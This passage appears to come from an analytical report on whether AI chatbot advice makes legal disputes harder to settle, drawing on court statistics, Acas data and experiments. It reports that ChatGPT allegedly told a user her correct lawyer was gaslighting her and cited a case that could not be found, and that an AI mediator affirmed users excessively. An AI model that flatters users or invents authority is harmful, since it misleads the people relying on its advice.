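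Even the dismissal figures are consistent with some of the additional claims being sound. Suppose a third of the flagged complaints exist only because of AI, and the other two-thirds were dismissed no more often than unflagged ones. Judges would then have had to dismiss 76% of the additional complaints to produce the overall rate of 61.1%. About a quarter would have survived or ended some other way. Cohen-Sasson also points out that if win rates hold steady while filings rise, more people win. The same applies to settlements. There are now about 500 more each quarter in the first 180 days alone, although nobody has checked how much those plaintiffs received.

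Being heard also has some value. Cohen-Sasson cites research on the dignity of taking part in a legal process, whatever the result. This benefit is smaller for someone who pays the $405 federal filing fee for a case that a judge dismisses within weeks, especially if a chatbot told her she would win.

The gains do not seem to go mainly to the poorest plaintiffs. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has more clearly helped people draft filings than obtain a remedy.

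Poorer people may have more to gain from chatbots as defendants. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles that collectors had won by default. In 4% they found defects that should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the debtor owed less than the court had ordered. If chatbots had persuaded those debtors to respond, their cases would have been contested instead of ending in default. Court statistics would have shown more conflict, but the chatbots would not have prevented any settlements and might have led to some.

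### How a backlog changes the bargaining

More filings could also affect settlement by making everyone wait longer. In the basic model, a longer wait often prevents impasses.

In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, the claimant will accept anything above $45,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $60,000. If the trial and its cost are two years further away, and each side treats money as worth 10% less for every year of waiting, the claimant's minimum falls to $36,450 and the defendant's maximum to $48,600. They can still settle, but for less. Two sides who could not settle before still can't, because the delay reduces both figures by the same proportion.

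The result changes if one of them minds the wait more. Suppose she has rent to pay, so $100 in two years is worth only $64 to her now, but $90 to him. Her minimum drops to $28,800 and his maximum only to $54,000. Even the optimistic pair from earlier, who couldn't make a deal because her minimum was $55,000 and his maximum was $50,000, could now settle for between $35,200 and $45,000, because the backlog lowers her minimum more than his maximum.

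If the defendant is the one short of cash, delay has the opposite effect. He gains by putting off payment, so a two-year wait cuts the most he would pay to settle from $60,000 to $38,400. A patient claimant's minimum falls only to $40,500, so the two can no longer agree on a figure. Interest on the eventual award would offset some of this by compensating her for the wait and charging him for it.

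Waiting also burdens the parties, with a lawyer's continuing bills, a flat the owner cannot sell, or months of worry. These burdens widen the settlement range just as trial costs do. In the earlier example of many lawsuits, an extra $5,000 in waiting costs per case would cut the share that cannot settle from 9% to 5%. The same $5,000 would exactly offset side-affirming advice that widened the average expectation gap by five points. The settlement rate in a strained court system could therefore stay steady while people's forecasts got worse.

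That depends on the parties taking the delay into account. If a chatbot tells a claimant she will probably win $100,000 but doesn't mention that it may take three years, the minimum settlement she will accept stays too high. Telling her how long the local court takes would lower that minimum without the chatbot having to say anything discouraging about her case.

A backlog can also delay settlements without preventing them. As Alexander and colleagues note, many cases settle soon after a judge refuses to dismiss them. If that ruling comes a year later, the settlement may too. A distant trial date also puts less pressure to settle on optimistic parties waiting for new evidence. Researchers who looked only at the first months of each case would count fewer settlements, even if just as many cases eventually settled.

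Cheap filing may also lead to nuisance settlements. If a hopeless complaint costs a plaintiff almost nothing to write and costs the defendant $5,000 to answer, the defendant may pay $3,000 to be rid of it. The longer the case would sit in a crowded court, the more the defendant will pay. Such settlements raise the settlement rate, but they aren't an improvement, and they could explain some of the increase that Shah and Levy found.

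In federal court, these effects of delay have mostly yet to appear. Self-represented cases were ending as quickly in 2023–25 as before the pandemic. But judges have more to read in each one. Docket entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in self-represented cases, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases with lawyers. The number of self-represented cases also grew, and by mid-2025 the total entries from them per court were 158% above the old average. This fits the earlier argument that AI may lead both sides to do more legal work instead of making trials cheaper.

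Federal courts cannot easily expand to meet the demand, because only Congress can add judgeships and it last added many in 1990. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a shortage of judges had already caused backlogs, even without the time judges spend on invented citations. State courts may reach their limit sooner. Some state judges already handle more than 100 cases in a morning, according to the panelists Saxena quotes. The people waiting there are often tenants, debtors and employees, who can least afford to hold out for a fair offer.

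## Settlement talks when a party has consulted AI

Court filings contain little about the settlement offers people refuse or their reasons for refusing. The best-documented dispute about AI and settlement is unusual because the two sides had already made a deal. A year later, one of them consulted ChatGPT and tried to undo the deal.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre lost her long-term disability benefits in November 2021, when her employer's insurer decided that she no longer qualified. She sued the insurer and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims over the policy in exchange for a payment. The court then dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again. In March 2026 the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), filed a complaint against OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over her actions after the dismissal.

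According to Nippon, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied four days later that there were no such errors and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because he had invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. She fired her lawyers, and on 22 January she filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. In it, she argued that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the settlement's terms.

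The judge refused on 13 February, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon Life Insurance Company of America counts 21 further motions, eight notices and a subpoena in that case. Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers in the second lawsuit, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept certain facts without proof. One paper appears in both of those lists, so the total for the two cases is 88.

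The judge's refusal and his conclusion that the settlement was valid are findings, but the rest is Nippon's account. Dela Torre clearly used ChatGPT, since she described it in a filing as a tool designed to help people like her. Nippon infers that ChatGPT wrote her papers, partly because of their style, which includes a scales-of-justice icon that ChatGPT also uses. One paper cited a decision that Nippon could not find but that ChatGPT summarized when Nippon asked about it. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) points out that Nippon did not sue Dela Torre, so she cannot dispute its account as a party to the case.

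Nippon's legal claims are that OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to breach the settlement, that it helped her abuse the court's process, and that it practised law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT can have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or aid an abuse of process (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and that the intent lay in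 how the company trained it. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and later news coverage does not seem to include a ruling on the motion.

If Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT did harm by discrediting Dela Torre's lawyer, the one adviser who had told her, correctly, that the case was over. She had asked about his behaviour, and the complaint does not describe ChatGPT giving her any odds of success. But she doubted the settlement before she uploaded his letter, and she might have gone to court anyway. She also had some reason to want a second opinion, since her lawyer was answering a complaint about his own work. A better adviser would have explained what she had signed and, if she still thought he had made mistakes, suggested that she ask another lawyer.

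The case also points to a cost that the basic model leaves out. Defendants settle partly to end a dispute, so they will pay less if the other side may reopen it. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000. If one settlement in 50 led to similar costs, a settlement would be worth $6,000 less to the defendant on average. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, the most the defendant would pay falls from $60,000 to $54,000, while the claimant still wants at least $45,000. The real effect is probably smaller, because a claimant who loses at trial can also keep filing papers. A single lawsuit doesn't show how often claimants do either.

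A ruling for Nippon could affect much more than settled cases. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, quotes the lawyer Eran Kahana, who argues that ChatGPT practised law because OpenAI had not built it to refuse such requests. If courts agreed, companies might stop their chatbots from discussing a user's own case. A chatbot then couldn't tell a tenant that she is sure to win $1,500, but it also couldn't tell her that $900 is a good offer.

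### What lawyers and mediators report

Lawyers have started to complain about AI in ordinary settlement talks too. In November 2026, Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reported that attorneys think clients' use of AI has made cases harder to resolve. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law and makes clients second-guess their lawyers more often.

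Unrealistic expectations could prevent a settlement by raising the lowest offer a claimant will accept. Irrelevant case law could give her reasons to defend that figure when the other side challenges it. Distrust may matter most, because a client can recover from a bad forecast if she trusts her lawyer, but if she thinks he is betraying her, she will discount whatever he tells her. According to Nippon, Dela Torre's case went wrong because of this kind of distrust.

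The Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, has warned separating couples against relying on AI for decisions about their divorce (Family Law, *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI for divorce*). Advice that affirms the user's side could plausibly do harm in a divorce. The couple may have years of grievances, each can give a chatbot a sincere but one-sided history, and they often have to keep cooperating over children after the money is settled.

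Employers report something similar about workplace complaints. Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes* covers a survey of employers by the insurance broker Gallagher. The 33% who mentioned AI were a third of the employers who had seen an increase in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, not of all employers, so the headline is misleading. They were also describing how staff prepare complaints, which does not necessarily make the complaints harder to resolve.

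Lawyers and mediators see settlement talks from the inside, which almost no researcher does, so their reports deserve some weight. But they mostly notice the hard cases. Suppose 100 clients consult a chatbot before they see a lawyer, and it raises the hopes of 20, lowers the hopes of 30 and leaves the rest unchanged. The lawyer will have long arguments with the 20, but may never learn that the chatbot made the 30 more reasonable. A couple who used a chatbot to agree on who keeps the house may never meet a mediator.

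Lawyers and mediators also have an interest in the answer, since AI may replace some of their work. When a lawyer calls a client's expectations unrealistic, he is comparing them with his own forecast, which may also be too optimistic. Sometimes the client may be right to resist a settlement, because the fee arrangement can give her lawyer a reason to settle for too little, and he may describe her objection as "second-guessing."

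Mediators could test their impressions fairly easily. A mediator often talks to each side in private, so she could ask both to estimate the claimant's chances and to say whether they had consulted AI. With answers from a few hundred cases, mediators could see whether the two sides' estimates are further apart when at least one side has consulted AI, and whether those cases settle less often. A difference would not prove that AI was the cause, because people in the most bitter disputes may be the most likely to look for extra advice.

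### More claims at Acas, and a steady share resolved

To tell whether settlement has become rarer, researchers need a count of disputes before anyone sues and a record of how they end. In Britain, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas) collects this information for employment disputes. Most workers must notify Acas before taking an employer to an employment tribunal. Acas then offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, a stage called early conciliation.

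In the year to March 2026, Acas dealt with over 150,000 notifications, 27% more than in the previous year. If AI advice had made these disputes much harder to settle, a growing share of them should have become tribunal claims. The table covers 2025. Its last column tracks disputes by the quarter in which workers notified them, and the other two group cases by the quarter in which they closed.

| Quarter of 2025 | Cases closed | Closed without any conciliation | Notifications that led to no tribunal claim |
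|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 31,940 | 24% | 68% |
| April to June | 34,039 | 20% | 66% |
| July to September | 36,132 | 20% | 64% |
| October to December | 37,372 | 19% | 68% |

The share of disputes that led to no claim was about 68% in 2024, fell by four points in the middle of 2025, and then recovered. A four-point fall means 36 claims from every 100 notifications instead of 32, an increase of an eighth. The fall may have been smaller, since one summary from Acas puts the recovery at only two points. Workers and employers also became more willing to talk, or Acas became better at persuading them to. According to Acas, 25% of cases had closed without conciliation a year before the last quarter in the table.

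This is some evidence against a large effect of AI advice on settlement, but it would be stronger if "no tribunal claim" usually meant that the two sides had settled. Of the disputes that workers notified in the last quarter of 2025, Acas settled 3,624, or roughly 9%. Another 59% or so ended with neither an Acas settlement nor a claim. Some of those workers made a private deal and others gave up, but the records do not separate the two. The same is true of the American plaintiffs who withdrew without explanation.

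The share of notifications that end without a claim could therefore stay the same even if chatbots made disputes harder to resolve. Suppose 68 out of 100 notifications used to end without a claim. Chatbots then encourage 27 more people to notify Acas, and 22 of them soon lose interest. The chatbots also make the other 100 disputes harder to resolve, so only 64 of those end without a claim. In total, 86 out of 127 notifications end without a claim, which is still about 68%.

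The figures for disputes that become tribunal claims look even better but are less informative. In the first quarter of 2026, 80% of these cases ended without a hearing, up one percentage point from the previous quarter, according to Acas. Over the whole year, Acas reports that only 7% of the cases it had dealt with ended in a hearing. The two figures are consistent if the 7% is a share of all notified disputes, because about a third of those become claims and a fifth of claims are heard.

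Both figures count only closed cases, though, and the tribunals are badly behind. Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, reports that new claims by individuals rose by 28% while the number the tribunals completed fell by 6%. Hearings now stretch into 2029, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (2026), so a case that doesn't settle may stay open for years, while one that settles closes at once. Many of the cases that AI advice might have kept from settling in 2025 would therefore still be open and missing from both figures.

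### What else moves the Acas figures

A rule change may partly explain the recovery at the end of 2025. In December 2025, the early conciliation period went from six weeks to 12. The extra time gives the two sides more chances to agree, but it also affects Acas's count of disputes that led to no claim. A worker who notified Acas just before Christmas could still have been in conciliation in mid-March, and may have filed a claim only after Acas had counted her dispute as one without a claim.

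The mix of disputes has also changed. Tribunals sort cases into tracks, from a fast track for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, to an open track for complex ones, such as discrimination. In the spring of 2025, 77% of fast-track disputes led to no claim, a higher share than on the other tracks, according to Acas. By the summer, open-track disputes made up 41% of individual cases, and Acas reports that their share had risen in every quarter it covered. A shift toward complex disputes can lower the overall share that end without a claim, even if people are just as willing to settle. For example, if 77% of simple disputes and 60% of complex ones end without a claim, an increase in the complex share from 35% to 45% lowers the overall rate by nearly two percentage points.

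Researchers would normally adjust for such a change, but doing so here could hide part of the effect they are looking for. For example, a worker who is owed wages might learn from a chatbot that she could also allege discrimination, and that advice would move her dispute to the open track.

Workers had other reasons to bring claims. *Extension of the Acas early conciliation period*, a briefing by the law firm DWF, lists greater awareness of employment rights, the Employment Rights Act 2025 and economic pressure, and adds that generative AI may be contributing. A new right can make settlement harder for a while, because neither side yet knows how tribunals will apply it. The backlog could push the settlement rate either way, depending on which side minds the wait more.

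Evidence that AI caused much of the increase in claims is weak. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that judges have warned that AI is adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. But judges describe AI's contribution to complexity as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The law firm didlaw calls the link between AI and the rise in claims speculation in *Why has there been such a huge increase in notifications to Acas*.

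Claims rose by 39%, while notifications rose by 27%. If workers and employers had resolved the same share of disputes as before, the two should have grown at about the same rate. The faster growth in claims suggests that somewhat fewer disputes ended at the first stage, as does the dip in mid-2025. However, the two percentages may not cover exactly the same period, and a harder mix of cases could account for the difference.

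Later figures will be hard to compare with these. According to Business Quarter's *Acas introduces changes to early conciliation* (2026), since 26 November 2026 Acas has been able to issue the certificate a worker needs for a tribunal claim without contacting the employer, if it has already concluded that a settlement is impossible. More cases may now close without conciliation because of this change alone.

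Acas could learn more by asking each worker, on the notification form, whether they used AI and what they thought their claim was worth. It could then compare similar disputes on the same track. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which tries to conciliate unfair-dismissal claims before deciding them, would be a useful second place to test this, because it is unaffected by Britain's new employment law and tribunal backlog.

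### Union bargaining

In the same year, Acas helped resolve 93% of the collective disputes it handled between employers and groups of workers. That figure does not show whether anyone in those disputes had consulted AI, and a single year's rate cannot show a trend.

AI advice could affect a strike even if it doesn't influence the negotiators, because union members often vote on the deal their negotiators bring back. Suppose 540 of 1,000 members would accept an offer and 460 would reject it. If 50 of the 540 ask a chatbot whether the offer is fair and change their minds, the deal fails by 510 votes to 490, even though both negotiating teams thought they had an agreement. An employer who fears such a vote might offer a little more at the start, or hold something back for a second round. A chatbot could also save a deal if members who were about to vote no learn from it how much a strike would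 cost them and what similar employers pay.

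## Designs that could bring the sides closer

A chatbot may help or hinder a settlement depending on what it makes people think about. In laboratory bargaining, having people spend a few minutes considering the flaws in their own case made impasses much rarer, and a chatbot could easily ask its users to do the same. Courts and mediators could also change the process, for example by giving both sides the same forecast of the likely outcome. The strongest evidence that forecasts help comes from a labour court in Mexico City.

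### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In the 1997 experiment with the Texas motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues gave 23 of their 49 pairs an extra task. After reading the file, each student in these pairs read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. Each student then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs went straight to predicting the award and bargaining.

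| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Claimant's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average rounds of bidding | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs of students failed to settle when they did not list weaknesses first, and only one pair failed when they did. The students who listed weaknesses still disagreed about the award, but the defendant was about as likely as the claimant to predict the higher amount.

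Besides writing a list, however, the students read that claimants' predictions were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs who disagreed a lot were less likely to settle (instructions reprinted in Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*). A student could guess from this what the researchers hoped to see, and could move her prediction by $10,000 without reconsidering any evidence.

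Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they thought too suggestive, then tried the exercise on law students playing the lawyers in the case. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award, even among those who strongly disliked ambiguity and were more biased than the rest. But it did not reduce the bias in the students' judgments of a fair settlement. Since disagreement about fairness also predicted impasse in the 1993 experiment, the exercise may not address an important part of the problem.

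A similar exercise by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did not lower practising lawyers' forecasts. The researchers suggested that people with more at stake in a real case may resist the exercise. A chatbot that asked users for weaknesses in their case would probably prevent some impasses, but it is unlikely to cut them by nine tenths.

### Warnings that did not work

Simpler measures have done worse. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues explained the self-serving bias to people in a simulated dispute, and this changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

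A reminder to be neutral also did little. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), law students argued an insider-trading case in class and then predicted who would win. Half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had represented the defendant. Before predicting, some students read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among these students and 31 among comparable students who had not read it. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

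Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which offering participants €100 for an accurate prediction did not help. Scientific American reports that asking people to write an essay about the other side's point of view did not help either.

A chatbot's standard warning that it has heard only one side will therefore probably have little effect. In the exercise that worked, people had to look for specific facts that counted against them.

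### What a chatbot could ask

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot whether to hold out for her full $1,500 deposit. Before giving an opinion, it could ask what the carpet looked like when she left, whether the landlord has photographs, and which of his points would worry her most if she were the judge. These questions might lead her to mention the wine stain. She would then list the weaknesses in her case, and the chatbot would add any she had missed.

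Having the chatbot write the whole list might be quicker, but nobody seems to have tested whether that works as well, and she could skim the list without thinking about it. Having the chatbot argue the landlord's case, instead of asking her to do it in an essay, has a similar problem. The chatbot would probably choose better arguments than she would, but she could still dismiss them as his excuses.

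Stating a range is more honest than stating a single figure, but people can read a range selectively. Suppose the chatbot tells both parties that a judge would probably award between $600 and $1,300, with $900 the most likely figure. If the tenant focuses on $1,300 and the landlord on $600, then after allowing for their hearing costs, she will take no less than $1,100 and he will pay no more than $900, so they cannot settle. If both had used the middle figure, they could have settled for anything from $700 to $1,200. A chatbot should therefore make the middle figure prominent and explain what would have to go right for the user to get the best one.

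Another approach is to break the forecast into parts. Spamann cites an experiment by Schweizer that eliminated the bias by asking people for each input to a probability calculation and then showing them the result. Suppose the claimant in the $100,000 case puts her chance of winning at 80%. To win, she must prove that the defendant was careless, that his carelessness caused the accident and that the accident caused her injuries. If she gives each point an 80% chance and the three are independent, her overall chance is only 51%. The minimum she would accept to settle falls from $65,000 to about $36,000.

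This method can also make a good claim look bad. A chatbot that split the same claim into six steps, each with a 90% chance, would put her overall chance at 53%. But if a judge who believes her on one step will probably believe her on the rest, her true chance could be far higher.

In the 1997 experiment, both bargainers listed their weaknesses, but with chatbots, perhaps only one would. Suppose the tenant and landlord both correctly expect $900. If listing her weaknesses lowers the tenant's expectation to $600, the least she will accept falls from $700 to $400, and the midpoint of the settlement range falls from $950 to $800. They would have settled anyway, so the exercise has only cost her money. A good adviser would aim for an accurate forecast, which means telling some people that their claim is stronger than they think.

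Babcock and colleagues proposed using the exercise in pretrial conferences and court mediation. They saw it as an advantage that neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists, because people then had no reason to hide their real weaknesses. But a list typed into a commercial chatbot may stay on a company's servers, and an opponent may try to obtain it. A user who knows this might leave out the worst facts, even though those matter most to the exercise.

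### An AI mediator that agreed too much

An adviser can sometimes challenge its user and still be too agreeable over a whole conversation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an AI system for pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator helps one party prepare before the parties meet. Human mediators often skip this step. In a survey that Bergen and Kraus cite, 34% of mediators had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

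Their system used GPT-4o in several roles. One module estimated the user's priorities and mood, another held the conversation, and a third checked every reply before the user saw it. A fourth wrote a summary for a human mediator. The researchers had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator.

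The AI affirmed the user in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them as 0.36 points less important. That could make a negotiation harder, because people who care strongly about every issue have less to trade. But the groups were small, and the affirmation may not have caused the difference.

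The critic rejected only 2.6% of the AI's messages. It judged them one at a time, and most were fine on their own. For example, when one user did not want to dust or vacuum, the AI called this a reasonable preference and sensibly suggested offering to do another chore instead. But when a third of the messages contain something like "that's reasonable", the user may conclude that an impartial mediator is on their side.

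Bergen and Kraus then instructed the conversation module to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. It also had to ask users what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently, how likely their plan was to work and what their backup was. The researchers also made the critic stricter. In a test with 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate, and the critic flagged 22.2% of messages. Because both modules changed at once, the result does not show which change had the larger effect. Bergen and Kraus recommend measuring affirmation over the whole session, which would directly address the critic's blind spot.

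Candour may have limited the gain in trust in the mediator, which was 0.67 points in the first study and 0.41 in the second. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and with so few students, the difference between the studies could easily be due to chance. Still, a user who dislikes a candid chatbot can easily switch to a more flattering one, though the evidence on how much flattery users want is mixed. A court or mediation service could reduce this problem by making a candid adviser part of its procedure. Parties could still consult another chatbot at home, but they would have heard candid advice at least once.

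None of the students went on to negotiate, so these experiments cannot show whether less affirmation leads to more settlements.

### Forecasts in a Mexican labour court

A field experiment in Mexico City measured settlements in real lawsuits. Most cases in the city's labour court come from workers who say an employer dismissed them without paying the severance the law requires, usually at least 90 days' wages. The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and resolved fewer than 30,000.

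*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of people at hearings, in which both sides were too optimistic. On average, workers gave themselves a 79% chance of winning, while employers' lawyers gave their own side 68%, leaving the worker 32%. The average gap was therefore 47 percentage points, and in the $100,000 example any gap above 30 points rules out a settlement.

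The researchers built a statistical model from thousands of finished cases. It used facts in the worker's initial filing, such as wage, hours and time in the job, to predict how the case would end and how much the worker would collect. The researchers randomly chose the hearings at which to present its forecasts. At those hearings, a team member spent about five minutes explaining the printed forecast to whoever was present and said it was only an average for similar cases.

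The first phase covered lawsuits at any stage, and the second covered first hearings. The table shows how many cases settled on the day.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Settled without a forecast | 6% | 16% |
| Increase with a forecast | 5 points | 4 points |
| Settled without a forecast, worker present | 19% | 27% |
| Increase with a forecast, worker present | 15.5 points | 14 points |

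The second-phase increases narrowly missed statistical significance on their own, but they were similar to the first-phase results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The published version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), concludes that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates. A leaflet that only advertised the court's free conciliation service had no effect, so the content of the forecast seems to have mattered.

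The forecasts also led to additional settlements, not just earlier ones. About three and a half years later, when nearly 90% of the cases had ended, settlements were still 11 percentage points more common where a worker had been present to receive a forecast.

### Why the worker had to be in the room

When only the worker's lawyer attended the hearing, the forecast had almost no effect, either that day or years later. Workers attended only 18% of the hearings, so most never received the forecast in person. Sadka and colleagues conclude that the lawyers did not pass it on.

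The lawyers had reasons not to. A private lawyer typically charged about $100 to file a case and then took 30% of whatever the worker collected. He might have 30 cases open at once, so he could take a risk on any one of them. The worker had only one case and had recently lost her job, so she might prefer a modest sum now to a larger one in three years. The forecasts worked only in cases with private lawyers, but public lawyers, who earned a fixed wage, had too few cases in the experiment for a clear comparison.

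Workers who attended might also have been more willing to settle. The result barely changed when the researchers accounted for this using the time of the hearing, which the court assigned randomly and which affected whether workers came. Some lawyers may also have forgotten the figures or explained them badly.

In a third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had come to the court for information but had not yet sued. Within two months, 39% of those without a forecast had settled, and the forecasts raised that share by about six percentage points. Only the workers received forecasts, so advising one side was enough to increase settlements.

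It did so even though workers remained too optimistic. The forecast lowered their average estimate of their chance of winning by only six points, from 89%. But a forecast can be useful without fully persuading everyone. In the earlier example of many lawsuits, a six-point fall in claimants' estimates alone would reduce the share of cases that cannot settle from 9% to 4%.

Clients can use a chatbot directly, so it could show a client a forecast that her lawyer would rather she did not see. That would be helpful if the forecast were accurate. But if Nippon's account of the Dela Torre case is right, ChatGPT led a client to distrust a lawyer who was correct.

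### Who gained from the Mexican settlements

The additional settlements do not seem to have typically come from workers giving up good claims. The share of cases that settled rose by about seven percentage points across the first two phases, and the share that ended in a ruling with no payment to the worker fell by about as much. In the third phase, workers who received a forecast were less likely to say two months later that they lacked money for food or basic bills.

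The forecast may have hurt some workers even though the average payment did not change significantly. Workers who received it in person did gain in an analysis that gave more weight to small payments. Fewer workers ended up with nothing, but perhaps fewer also received very large awards, so a worker with an unusually strong claim could have settled for too little.

The forecasts also reflected how badly the court served workers, who collected about half of the legal minimum on average. More than half of those who won a judgment collected nothing, often because the employer had hidden its assets. If the law entitles a worker to $1,000 and workers like her usually collect $500, accepting $450 today may be her best choice. But her employer then saves $550 by being hard to collect from. Later forecasts based on settlements like hers could stay low even after the court gets better at enforcing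 its rulings.

Sadka and colleagues compare the forecasts to telling parents what public schooling is worth, which helps parents choose but does not improve the schools. One partial remedy is to show people both what the law entitles them to and what they are likely to collect, as the first phase did. Only 27% of the workers knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' pay.

### One forecast for both sides

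In the first phase, both sides received the same sheet, a neutral forecast in the strict sense. In the second, the worker's sheet showed how often workers in similar cases collected nothing, and the employer's showed how much workers collected on average when they won. Each side learned about the risk it was more likely to ignore, the reverse of side-affirming advice. The effect on settlement was about the same in both phases. A shared sheet may still be the better design, because a party who found out that the other side had different figures might stop trusting both sheets.

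A neutral forecast also requires both sides to supply the same facts. The tenant and the landlord could write one statement together and mark what they disagree about. Suppose they mainly disagree about whether the stain was there before the tenant moved in. The forecast might be $1,400 if the judge believes the tenant and $400 if the judge believes the landlord.

The tenant and landlord no longer have to argue about the law, only about who will be believed. If the tenant thinks she has an 80% chance of being believed and the landlord thinks she has a 40% chance, she expects $1,200 and he expects $800. She will accept $1,000 and he will pay up to $1,100, so they can settle without agreeing about the stain.

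If a shared forecast is wrong, both sides will settle easily for the wrong amount. A lawyer who misjudges a type of claim affects only their own clients, but a popular forecasting tool could make the same mistake in thousands of settlements, and few cases would go to trial and expose it. Courts that used such a tool would need to send some cases to experts, or compare its forecasts with actual rulings, to find these errors.

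The forecast can also hurt whichever side knows less. In the earlier example of private information, the claimant cannot tell whether the defendant's case is weak or strong. An accurate forecast that averages over both possibilities puts her chance of winning at 50%, so suppose an AI suggests settling for $50,000. A defendant with a weak case accepts, because he would have paid up to $85,000. A defendant with a strong case refuses, because his maximum is $45,000. If every refusal leads to a trial, half the cases are tried and the claimant averages $32,500. If she had demanded $85,000 instead, she would have averaged $50,000 with the same number of trials. A forecast is safer for her if the defendant has to disclose his important documents first.

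### Proposed figures and AI mediators

Stark and Milyavsky describe research showing that negotiators value an offer less just because the other side made it. The landlord might refuse $900 from the tenant but accept the same figure from a neutral mediator. An AI could suggest a figure and ask each side privately whether it would accept. If either refused, the other would learn only that there was no deal, so neither would weaken their position by saying yes.

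The parties could also give the AI their limits in confidence and settle at the midpoint if the limits overlap, as the students in the 1997 experiment did with their sealed bids. If the tenant enters her true minimum of $700 and the landlord his true maximum of $1,200, they settle at $950. But she would get $1,100 by claiming a minimum of $1,000. If he also exaggerates and enters $900, there is no deal, even though their true limits overlap by $500. Better software cannot remove this temptation to bluff, and Sadka and colleagues cite a result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that bargaining can fail even when both sides would prefer a settlement.

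AI mediators have had less testing in disputes over money. Bergen and Kraus describe tools that help a human mediator by rewording hostile messages, suggesting when to step in and proposing solutions on request. They also describe the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group with different political views might support and ranks them by how much each member is likely to approve. Agreeing on a political statement is probably easier than agreeing on $900, because nobody has to pay for the statement. AI help can also favour one side. A negotiation coach they mention raised sellers' profits by nearly 60%, but that figure doesn't measure whether more deals took place.

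Confidentiality is a harder problem for an AI mediator than for an adviser. Suppose the mediator knows that the landlord would pay $1,200, and the tenant asks it whether to hold out for $1,100. The mediator would give away his limit by encouraging her, but it would mislead her by discouraging her. Bergen and Kraus avoided this problem by giving their system no information about the other parties' preferences. They acknowledge that it therefore could not find trades that required knowing what the others wanted. For example, the tenant might be glad to clean the carpet herself for $200, but an AI that had spoken only to her would not know that the landlord would agree.

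### Separate agents or a common one

Whether people share one AI or each have their own matters more when the AI acts as an agent, negotiating or making bookings for its user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios. In all of them, people's requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's appointments or a group food order, but none involved a legal dispute.

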